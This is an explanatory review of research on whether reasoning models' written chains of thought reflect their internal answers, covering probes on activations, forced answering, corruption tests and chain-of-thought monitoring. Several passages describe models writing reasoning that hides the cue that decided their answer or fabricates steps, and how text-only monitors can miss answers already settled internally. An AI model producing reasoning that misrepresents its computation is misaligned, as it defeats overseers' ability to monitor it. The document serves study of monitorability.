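# Comparing a reasoning model's written reasoning with its internal answer, and what restricted access to deployed models prevents

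## What is being compared

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its thinking before it answers. This text, called its written reasoning or chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached the answer, and people increasingly read it as one. The model also has an internal state, made up of many numbers that researchers can record and analyse. Sometimes these numbers already strongly indicate one answer while the text still reads as undecided.

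Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reasoning Theater*. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download, a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. They had trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's eventual answer from the numbers inside the network. At the end of the question, before the model had written any reasoning, the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90%. The model then wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in B did not change.

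The same model behaved differently on a question about the output of a line of Python code. At the start, the probe leaned towards option B, which would be right in Python 2, and the probability it gave B rose to about 90% after the model had gone through the choices. At step 38, the model considered the difference between Python 2 and Python 3. It corrected itself in the text, and the probe switched to option C at about the same point.

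In the Python question, the text changes along with the internal answer state, which is whatever information about the eventual answer a researcher can recover from inside the network. In the history question, the text still reads as deliberation after that state has settled. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, and they found it more often on easy questions than on hard ones.

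### How the text can do real work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the tokens so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The model uses this same process to write its reasoning and then its final answer.

Reasoning models differ from other language models in their training. Developers let them write at length and then reward them mostly for getting the final answer right, though actual training is more complicated (DeepSeek, for example, combined more than one reward). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training on final answers shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Little in this process rewards a model for being brief or for stating an answer as soon as it has one.

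A language model passes its input tokens through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Every layer revises that list, partly by using the lists for earlier tokens, and passes it to the next layer. These lists, one for each token at each layer, are called activations, and a probe takes them as input. To train their probes, Boppana and colleagues collected the activations of every layer at every token of the model's responses.

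In a Transformer, information can move up through the layers and forward along the text, but not back down. If a high layer computes an intermediate result that a low layer needs to continue, the model can only pass it down by writing it out as text. Each token produced at the top layer is fed back in at the bottom as input to everything that follows.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model to add 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34. It added the numbers in pairs, wrote down 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then gave the total, 492. Once "181" is in the text, the next pass through the network can start from it and use all of its layers for the rest of the sum. Korbak and colleagues therefore compare written reasoning to working memory, and argue that any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the written reasoning at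 some point.

That argument applies to tasks that need many steps in a row, but a question about the meaning of a historical term may need so few that a single pass is enough. Later tokens also draw on the activations of earlier tokens as well as their wording, so a long text might help by giving the network more room to compute, whatever the words are. For this reason, Wang (2026), in the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, asks researchers to distinguish between the content of the visible text, the path of the hidden states, and the amount of serial computation.

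The evidence is mixed on whether extra computation alone explains the benefit of written reasoning. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy was no better than when the model answered directly. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, which together with the first result suggests that the benefit came from the content. Wang cites other experiments in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit on some tasks. So a model can compute its answer through its written reasoning, but whether it did so has to be checked for each trace (one complete instance of written reasoning).

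### Three questions under one name

Researchers discuss most of this under the heading of faithfulness. The usual definition, which Lanham and colleagues quote from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), is that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) adopts this loose definition for lack of a better one, but argues that existing tests fall short of it because they look only at a model's outputs. They can show that the outputs are consistent with each other, but not what happened inside the model.

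Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a more exact standard. They require an explanation to be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, roughly a simplified causal model that gets the important parts right. Each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, no critical cause should be missing, and the reasoning should be sound. They sensibly hedge on soundness, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They also say that the text need not report every internal operation. None of the four requirements mentions time, but a step that comes too late to change anything would fail the first.

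Definitions this broad leave room for at least three different questions, and the literature often runs them together.

*Does the text name the causes of the answer?* Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. The perimeter is 30 cm, but the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. If the model answers 32 and never mentions the hint, its text has left out what decided the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the text acknowledges it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Barez and colleagues report about 39% for DeepSeek-R1 from a different study, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on the test, not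 only on the model.

One question is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the written reasoning and one directly from the prompt. A model that takes the direct route can still write reasoning that fits its answer perfectly, so an experimenter has to change the text and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Deleting steps shows whether the model needs its reasoning, while planting an error shows whether the reasoning constrains what the model does next. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls dependence on the text "causal" faithfulness, as opposed to "explanatory" faithfulness, and notes that causal faithfulness requires the explanation to be written before the answer.

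*Does the text show when the answer settled?* Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, call this temporal faithfulness and ask whether a model keeps writing after its answer has become recoverable. They distinguish this from whether the written premises entail the answer and whether the visible steps caused the internal computation. The central concept is the commitment point, the step after which the model's answer no longer changes. High confidence at one moment does not establish that the model has reached this point. In the Python example, the probe stood at about 90% for option B, but the answer still changed.

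The three are easy to confuse because one trace can fail on all of them. Barez and colleagues retell a case in which a prompt gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, with an invented intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. The hint was the real cause of the answer, the derivation did not produce it, and the answer was present from the beginning.

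But a trace can have one fault without the other. Parekh and Goyal give the example of a valid proof followed by a long restatement, where the logic is fine and only the timing is off, and of a short invalid proof, where only the logic is wrong. The "New World Order" trace may be like the first example. Everything in it could be true, and the considerations it goes through may be the ones that favour option B. If it misleads, it does so by suggesting that the matter was still open. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* that written reasoning can improve a model's answers and still be an unreliable report of when the answer formed.

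### The earlier work

The early studies used models that had not been trained to reason at length, but they established the comparison that later work makes. Turpin and colleagues (2023), as Barez and colleagues summarise them, rearranged the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations justified the chosen option without ever mentioning its position. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, and in a separate test they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems,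 but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did, which fits the idea that a more capable model more often has the answer before it reasons. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged the study's main weakness, that they had no separate way to see the model's real internal process. Cutting off the reasoning showed when the model's stated answer stopped changing, and later work added probes to examine what happens inside the model.

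### Why the timing matters

The question matters mostly because people rely on the text. Korbak and colleagues, about forty people including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, propose relying on it for safety. An automated monitor reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of an intent to misbehave, and the system can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. They want developers to measure how well such monitoring works, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and release. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also recommends monitorability as a key metric in development and deployment decisions. Researchers commonly rely on the text too. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify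 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it classified 21.7% as basing methods or safety arguments on the text being a true account of the computation.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that monitoring a model's written reasoning will catch problems. On hard enough tasks, a model has to think in text to succeed. On other tasks, it may still tend to think in text, but they do not regard this tendency as robust. If a model commits early, with its answer already settled when the question ends, it does not need the text for that question, and only the weaker second reason applies. A monitor that only reads the text may also detect the answer late. In the history example, the text showed the model trying to remember something when the probe already read B with high confidence.

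It is less clear how worrying this is. Recalling the meaning of a term is much simpler than planning a sophisticated cyberattack, and Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms would probably require extended reasoning of a kind that has to pass through text, though they leave open whether all of them would. They also suggest checking monitors against the model's activations, to see whether the parts of a trace that a monitor marks as important stand out there too.

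Settling on an answer early is not in itself deception or error. Someone who knows the capital of Australia may still run through the alternatives before writing it down in an exam. Goodfire, the company where most of the paper's authors work, says in its post *Reasoning Theater* that "performative" is not meant to ascribe deception to models. The post adds that if only accuracy matters, a model may do well to keep reasoning when it is already confident. The Python question supports this, since stopping at 90% would have given the wrong answer. Lanham and colleagues had also allowed that reasoning written after the conclusion can be faithful. But when a model commits early, a reader cannot infer from hesitant text that it was still undecided.

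To make the comparison, researchers first find the commitment point, usually by cutting a trace at successive steps and making the model answer immediately. They then read the model's internals at those same steps and score the gap between that reading and what the text shows so far. The reading must also be tested, because a probe can predict an answer from information that the model never uses to decide. Boppana and colleagues could examine DeepSeek-R1's internals because its parameters are public. Whether such results transfer to the models most people use is a separate question, as is how much access the makers of those models allow. Some show outsiders only a shortened rewriting of the reasoning.

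## Finding the commitment point by cutting the reasoning short

The most direct way to find a model's commitment point is forced answering, which means cutting a trace short and making the model answer at once. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a procedure for locating a single decisive sentence.

### The procedure

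The experimenter starts with a question and a complete trace, and splits the trace into sentences at the closing punctuation. A trace of n sentences yields n + 1 prefixes, from no reasoning to the whole trace, each one sentence longer than the last.

The model receives each prefix in a prompt that contains, in order, the question, the marker that opens the model's thinking, the sentences kept so far, the marker that closes the thinking, and a suffix that all but forces the model to answer. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Scalena and colleagues used the suffix `Therefore, the final answer is \boxed{`. Because it ends with an opening brace, the next token has to begin the answer.

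The model computes a probability for every possible next token at that position, and the experimenter records the highest one as pᵢ, where i is the number of sentences kept. (The paper prints pᵢ as an "arg max", which would be the most probable token itself, but the calculations only make sense if pᵢ is that token's probability.) The model then writes out its answer, always taking the most probable token, and a program checks whether it matches the answer given after the full trace, counting 3/2 and 1.5 as the same. The check doesn't use the answer key, so a model that settles on a wrong answer can also have a commitment point.

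Two of these probabilities serve as reference points. The model's confidence without any reasoning is p₀, and its confidence after the full trace is pₙ. The threshold τ lies halfway between them:

τ = p₀ + (pₙ − p₀)/2

Every prefix then falls into one of three stages. If pᵢ is at or below τ, the model has made *no guess*. If pᵢ is above τ but the answer differs from the final one, the model is at a *mid-guess*. If pᵢ is above τ and the answer matches the final one, the model has reached its *final guess*. The commitment boundary, i*, is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

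An invented trace of six sentences shows how this works. Suppose the model's final answer is 72.

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | pᵢ | Rise | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 0.25 | – | no guess |
| 1 | 48 | 0.27 | 0.02 | no guess |
| 2 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.03 | no guess |
| 3 | 72 | 0.88 | 0.58 | final guess |
| 4 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.02 | final guess |
| 5 | 72 | 0.91 | 0.01 | final guess |
| 6 | 72 | 0.93 | 0.02 | final guess |

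Here τ = 0.25 + (0.93 − 0.25)/2 = 0.59. Confidence crosses this threshold at the third sentence, which also brings the largest rise, so i* = 3. The last three sentences do not change the answer and add 0.05 to the confidence. Scalena and colleagues call reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

This definition can place i* before the model has settled on its final answer. Suppose the model in the example had made a mid-guess, and was fairly sure of 60 after the second sentence, with p₂ = 0.70. The largest rise would then be the 0.43 at sentence 2, so i* would fall there even though the answer changed later. An appendix to the paper avoids this by defining pᵢ as the probability of the first token of the *final* answer. On that definition p₂ could be at most 0.30, and i* would return to sentence 3. But the mid-guess stage needs the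 first definition, because it depends on the model being confident of some other answer. Anyone who repeats the procedure would benefit from recording both probabilities and checking that the answer at i* is the final one.

### Where the boundary falls

Scalena and colleagues applied the procedure to three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it from Google. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics), AIME 2025 (harder competition problems), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science).

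Confidence mostly rose in a jump. When each gpt-oss-20b trace on MATH-500 was rescaled so that p₀ became 0 and pₙ became 1, most prefixes had values near 0 or 1. Across 3,119 traces, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest.

The jump came much earlier in some models than in others. Gemma often reached its boundary after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the set of questions, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43–68%. In the most extreme case, about 87% of the reasoning came after the answer had stabilised. Confidence stayed above τ after the boundary in every analysed trace.

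It is hard to tell from a sentence's wording whether it comes before or after the commitment point. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after that point as before it. In Qwen3-14B's traces, roughly 12% of sentences began with "but" both before and after.

Most gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500 began with no guess. A large share went straight from there to the final guess, but many others first took up one or more other answers, called mid-guesses, and dropped them before the boundary. Mid-guesses had an average probability of 0.69, and traces with them averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. Mid-guesses seem to depend more on the problem than on the particular trace. When the model attempted the same problem twice, the two sets of mid-guesses had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. Noise from interrupting the model at odd moments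 would probably not produce the same wrong answers repeatedly.

The number of mid-guesses depends partly on the threshold τ. It fell steadily as τ moved from 30% to 70% of the way between p₀ and pₙ, but on ZebraLogic, mid-guesses still outnumbered the no-guess steps at the strictest setting. The threshold doesn't affect i*, which depends only on the rises.

### Changing the numbers

If the boundary separates reasoning that matters from reasoning that does not, errors should do more damage before it than after it. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 by shifting a random share of the numbers in a trace up or down by 1 to 5. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they cut the trace at the boundary and altered numbers in the part before it. In both conditions, they then forced the model to answer.

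| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives, altered before the boundary | Answer survives, altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large and in the expected direction, but the two conditions are not quite symmetrical. Altering the later numbers leaves the original derivation intact, so the model can still get the answer from it. When the trace stops at the boundary, the model has no later restatement to use. The boundary sentence may also be where the result first appears. If so, altering a number there can change the answer directly, regardless of the role the earlier steps played.

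The later text also affects the answer. When half its numbers were altered, more than a quarter of the answers changed, even though the correct derivation still appeared above it. The truncation results therefore support only the narrower claim that the model did not need this text to reach the same answer. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the text useless, since it might help calibrate the model's confidence or support later turns in a conversation.

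### Which traces the results describe

The most important limit on these results comes from the choice of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace on a question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which the full reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes sense for their purpose, because there is no largest rise worth locating in a trace where confidence doesn't rise.

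But it removes the easy questions, where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning. In their "New World Order" trace, the probe's confidence was already above 90% when the question ended. If a forced answer had agreed with the probe, the trace would have failed at least one of the two conditions, because a confidence that starts at 0.9 cannot rise by 0.5. A figure such as "the boundary falls at 43–68% of the tokens" therefore describes questions on which reasoning helped. It does not measure how often a model has its answer before it starts to write, and an average over all questions would probably put the boundary earlier.

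The selection also affects two of the findings. Every trace that passes must gain at least 0.5 in confidence somewhere, so some of the contrast between low and high values results from the selection itself, though the selection doesn't require most of the gain to come in one sentence. Scalena and colleagues also conclude, in contrast to Boppana and colleagues, that the position of the boundary depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. But the selection removes the easiest questions, which leaves a much narrower range of difficulty to compare, so the two findings may not conflict.

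### The largest rise and the last change

A commitment point can be defined as the largest rise or, more strictly, as the last change in the forced answers. Both definitions give sentence 3 in the six-sentence example, but on real traces the two points can be far apart.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a strict definition of commitment to arithmetic problems, under which an early correct answer does not count if any later forced answer is wrong. By that standard, the models committed near the end of the trace. They could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but their forced answers then became wrong for part of the reasoning before becoming correct again. The paper concludes that information about the answer was available early, but the models had not yet settled on it.

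This counts against the early boundaries, though some of the difference comes from the definition. Under a strict rule, one stray answer late in the trace moves the commitment point later, even if the interruption caused that answer. More frequent cuts also give more chances to find a stray answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, counted traces that held a correct answer early but still ended wrong. Among the same 240 traces, they found 5 when they forced an answer every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and 7 when they forced one every 256. A study should state its rule and the spacing of its cuts, and preferably report both the largest rise and the last change.

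Both definitions rely on the one continuation that the model wrote. Zhou and colleagues tested whether other continuations would reach the same answer. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, continue four times from each of 379 points where its forced answer was correct. At 348 points, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. On average, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points. A correct forced answer was therefore usually a good predictor of the model's final answer.

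Another of their experiments shows how the guide can fail. At 90 of those points, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice a mistake and named a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When free to continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, almost the same as without the inserted sentence (94.4%).

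A forced answer can reflect the last thing in the text more than the answer the reasoning is heading toward. The planted sentence was artificial, but models do write provisional results and then check them. An answer forced partway through might be one the model had partly settled on, or just the most recent number in the text. Continuing the trace several times from the same point helps distinguish these cases, but it takes considerably more compute.

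### Choices that move the result

Scalena and colleagues cut the reasoning after sentences, while Boppana and colleagues split it into paragraphs at blank lines. A model may settle on an answer partway through a sentence or paragraph, so the recorded position can be later than the true one, and longer steps can increase the delay. Longer steps can also make a gradual rise in confidence look sudden. If confidence rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 over three sentences, cutting only between paragraphs may show a single jump of 0.6.

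**The wording of the suffix.** Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's thinking and began its answer in the format their prompt had asked for, leaving only the letter to fill in. They chose the wording that most often made the model reply immediately with one of the four letters. Zhou and colleagues tested their own wording on traces where the model also gave an answer without it. The two answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. They conclude that the wording matters little, which seems fair for averages, but a disagreement in one case out of seven is quite a lot for a claim about a single trace.

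Since pᵢ is the probability of only the answer's first token, it can't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token. In one AIME trace, the final answer was 49, and its first token was "4". At earlier steps the model would have answered 420, 406, 40 or 44, which also begin with that token, so a high probability for "4" would look like confidence in 49. Scalena and colleagues discarded such traces, about 9% on average. The rate was close to zero for multiple-choice questions, around 11% on MATH-500, and 57% for Gemma on AIME 2025, where the model often wrote a sum such as 21 + 56 − 7 instead of a single number. Computing the probability of the whole answer would be one way to avoid the problem.

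Some models do not give a usable answer when their reasoning is cut short. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret words like "some" and "or", dropped 1,163 of Qwen3.5-9B's traces on "some" because at least one cut in each trace gave an invalid answer. Its results for that model describe only the remaining traces. Scalena and colleagues count an unreadable answer as no guess, which keeps the trace but can make the model look undecided when it only failed to follow the format. Either choice can bias the result, so a study should report how often cuts gave no usable answer.

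**Traces that never finished.** Experimenters usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and a trace that hits the limit has no final answer of its own. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that this nearly reversed a conclusion. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, models that reasoned before answering seemed to commit to the wrong answer less often, in 45–95% of runs depending on the condition. But 31 of the 35 runs that showed no commitment had run out of tokens mid-reasoning. With 4,096 tokens, the rates were 85–100% and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared. Scalena and colleagues guarded against this problem by checking for the marker that ends the thinking.

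**Averages over a changing group.** Many studies plot the accuracy of forced answers against the number of tokens written. Traces on easy problems finish early, so those that remain at high token counts come increasingly from hard problems. For the 1.5B model, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Yet the traces still unfinished at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points over that interval. Average accuracy fell only because the traces that finished, most of them correctly, were no longer counted. Such a curve can suggest that models abandon correct answers as they keep reasoning, when they rarely do. Following a fixed group of traces avoids this problem.

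A model rarely stops reasoning in the middle of an argument, so what it does when forced to stop may not reflect what it would otherwise have done. Boppana and colleagues suspect that this affects small models most. In the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1, their probes predicted the final answer much better than forced answering did. In the 14B and 32B versions, forced answering did well in the first half of the trace but got worse in the second, perhaps because the model built a plausible answer from the calculation that the cut had interrupted.

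The opposite error is also possible. After the cut, the model runs through all its layers again for each token of the suffix and the answer, and during those passes it may work out something it had not worked out when the trace stopped. A correct forced answer therefore shows that the text so far was enough for the model to answer, but not that the model had already reached the answer when the trace stopped.

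A trace of n sentences needs up to n + 1 runs, so a trace of 300 sentences needs up to 301. The model writes only a short answer in each run, but thousands of traces still require a lot of computation. Scalena and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for practical use on new traces, so they trained probes to predict the boundary from activations. Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of runs by cutting only once every 512 tokens, which locates the boundary much less precisely.

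### Corrupting steps instead of cutting them

An experimenter can also put an error in a step to see whether the answer follows it. An error can mislead a model even in a step the model doesn't need, as happened with the altered numbers after the boundary. Scalena and colleagues prefer cutting because the effect of an error depends on how the model interprets the altered text. The model may detect the mistake, ignore it, or work out the right value without writing it down.

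Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the corrupting approach. They changed a step such as "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", removed everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They start from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest competitor, divided by the typical spread of that model's scores so that different models are comparable. The measure itself is the percentage of the margin that the error destroys:

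NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. A value near zero means the error made little difference, and a negative value means the model preferred the correct answer more strongly after the corruption. Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon, k*, as the step with the highest average value, excluding the first step.

The paper reports tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks, with 100 examples per task. On grade-school arithmetic, the average score was above 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and about 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On a logic task, Gemma answered 99% of the questions correctly but scored −52.5, so its written steps seem, if anything, to have hindered it. The paper puts the horizon at 70–85% of the chain and suggests that a model could skip most of what follows.

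The results in the paper's own table are less tidy than that range. The horizon came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic and between steps 9 and 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task. In the logic task, it came at step 11 of 16 for Gemma but at the last step for the other two models, so there were no later steps in which influence could decay. All three are ordinary instruction-following models, which don't produce the long traces of a reasoning model.

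Ye and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the design. Because they corrupt a step and also cut everything after it, a low value at step k could mean either that the model does not rely on that step or that the steps before it were already enough. A plain cut just before step k would help to separate these explanations, which is a good reason to use the two methods together.

The results of corruption studies also depend on where the text states its answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked solutions to grade-school problems. When the solutions ended with a line giving the answer, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed that line and changed nothing else, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the final steps came from the line that repeated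 the result. When Garcia left the reasoning correct but made the last line wrong, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63–100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%.

Garcia proposes three precautions for experiments that corrupt the reasoning. Experimenters should first ask the question without any reasoning, because corruption won't affect the performance of a model that does equally well without it. They should also note where the text states the answer, and corrupt every part of the chain. The first two precautions would also help with cutting. If the model states its result in sentence 3 and then checks it, the trace will show a jump at sentence 3, and the experimenter should know whether the model had just written the answer down.

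### What access the method needs

Forced answering does not require a model's activations, but it does require three other things.

The experimenter needs the full, original trace. Cutting a reasoning summary short would only show how the model responds to text it did not write.

The experimenter must also be able to insert part of a trace into the model's reasoning as if the model had just produced it, end the reasoning there, and start the answer. Pasting the partial trace into an ordinary message is a different experiment, because the model would be reading an argument from a user and could start its reasoning over.

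The last requirement is access to some of the token probabilities. The largest-rise definition uses only the probability of the most likely next token, and Boppana and colleagues used the twenty most likely tokens, keeping the answer letters among them. Without any probabilities, an experimenter can still record the forced answers and look for the last change, but cannot compute τ or the largest rise. An open-weight model offers all three kinds of access to anyone with the hardware to run it.

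## Reading the answer from the model's activations

With an open-weight model, an experimenter can also look for the answer without interrupting the reasoning, by recording the activations the model computes as it writes. Recording them doesn't change the trace. But each token has thousands of activation values, and they aren't labeled to show which ones relate to the answer. Several methods can predict the answer from these values, and they differ in how much training they need and in the errors they make.

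### A linear probe on a single token

A linear probe takes the activation h of one token at one layer. For a question with four options, it computes four scores:

scores = W h + b

Each option's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, using that option's row of weights in W, plus its constant in b. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In training, the experimenter adjusts W and b until the probabilities fit the known answers for a large set of activations.

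Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large classifier might compute the answer itself from information about the question in the activations. Researchers would then learn little about the model from the classifier's success. A weighted sum is much less able to do this, though it can still use clues in the activations.

Training a linear probe takes little computation, and storing the activations is often the harder part. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers, each producing 7,168 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is almost 0.9 megabytes per token, or about 0.9 terabytes for a thousand traces of a thousand tokens each.

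Single-token probes perform poorly on long traces. Boppana and colleagues trained one to predict DeepSeek-R1's final choice from any token in a response. At its best layer, it was right 31.85% of the time, compared with about 28% for guessing. They suggest that no single token reliably holds the answer. This is plausible because a token in the middle of a sentence mostly helps predict the next word, and the network can retrieve the answer from an earlier token when needed.

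Their comparison was slightly unfair to the linear probe, which they trained with settings chosen for a different kind of probe. But the forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports a similar result for Google's Gemma-3-27B, with linear probes tuned separately at each layer. The experiment used 500 two-option questions and probed the last 100 tokens of traces that averaged 260 tokens. When the model had to end by choosing one of the options, the probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10.

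### An attention probe over the whole prefix

An attention probe uses all the tokens written so far and learns which ones to rely on. In its simplest form, for a prefix of t tokens at one layer, it computes:

aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

scores = Σⱼ aⱼ V hⱼ + b

Both sums run over the t tokens. The learned vector q gives each token a relevance score, and the first line turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. V converts each token's activation into scores for the answer options, as W does in the linear probe. The second line takes the weighted sum of the answer scores, and a softmax again gives the probabilities.

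Suppose only one token in a 100-token prefix holds the answer. A plain average would give it a weight of 0.01. If q gives that token a relevance score of 7 and all the others 0, its weight is e⁷ / (e⁷ + 99), or about 0.92.

Boppana and colleagues took their probe design from earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues. The attention probe scored 87.98% on the same DeepSeek-R1 responses where the linear probe scored 31.85%. That score is averaged over all positions in a response and then over questions, so it includes readings from very early in the text.

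They also trained an attention probe on randomly assigned answers, which scored 28.24%. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads information out of the model and doesn't solve the questions itself. This evidence is limited, because random answers contain nothing that could carry over to new questions, so even a probe powerful enough to solve the questions would have scored at chance. A classifier given only the text is a more useful comparison, because it shows how well the answer can be predicted from the wording alone.

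An attention probe takes little more compute to run than a linear one, since its sums can be updated by adding one term for each new token. Its typical failure comes from pooling over the whole prefix. Once the text contains a sentence such as "so B must be right", the probe can give that sentence most of the weight, and its output then only reflects what the model has already written. Pooling this way can also mix early and late reasoning, which is why Scalena and colleagues limited their probe to a window of recent steps.

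### How to train a probe

Boppana and colleagues' procedure is worth following, with a few changes. They started with 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b answered them using the sampling settings their developers had reported. The limit for DeepSeek-R1 was 30,000 tokens, enough that few traces should end without an answer.

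The label for each trace should be the model's own final answer, even when it is wrong, because the probe is meant to predict what the model will say. A probe trained on the correct answers learns to predict something else, and its labels don't match the model's answer on any question the model gets wrong. The forum post used correct answers as labels. Gemma answered 86% of the questions correctly, so a probe that read its choice perfectly would have scored only 86%.

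Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on responses cut at random points, giving it only the part before each cut. A probe trained only on complete traces could learn to rely on the closing statement, which would make it useless on text that ends before that statement. Random cuts train the probe on short prefixes as well as long ones.

The test set has to consist of whole questions that the probe has never seen. Neighbouring tokens in a trace have similar activations and the same label, so a probe trained on some of them can recognise the others. Boppana and colleagues held out 528 questions. If the model has answered each question several times, all the traces for a question belong on the same side of the split, as in Scalena and colleagues' study. According to the forum post, 500 traces of 100 tokens each give 50,000 activations but only 500 independent examples. Each activation contains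 about 5,000 numbers, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the training set and needs a strong penalty on large weights.

Since nobody knows in advance which layer holds the answer, Boppana and colleagues trained a separate probe for each one. In DeepSeek-R1, the probes failed in the early layers, began to work quite suddenly at about layer 20, and worked best at layer 32. In gpt-oss-120b, the probes worked in roughly the last two-thirds of the layers and had some success in the first few.

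A probe can fail on a layer that contains the answer. With a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) of 0.001, the attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy, but with a rate of 0.00001 it stayed at about 25.5%, no better than guessing. In a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, probes failed on most layers but did well on a few, and Boppana and colleagues suspect unstable training was the cause. The layer also needs to be chosen on data separate from the test data. Boppana and colleagues report the test accuracy of whichever layer did best, which makes the figure slightly too high. This hardly matters when accuracy is 60 points above guessing, but it could create an apparent effect when accuracy is only 5 points above.

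A probe's confidence is meaningful only if it is calibrated, which means that it matches how often the probe is right. To check this, an experimenter groups the test readings by confidence and sees whether, for example, about 80% of those near 0.8 are correct. DeepSeek-R1's probes passed this check on MMLU-Redux and on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, which they were not trained on. The gpt-oss-120b probes were overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

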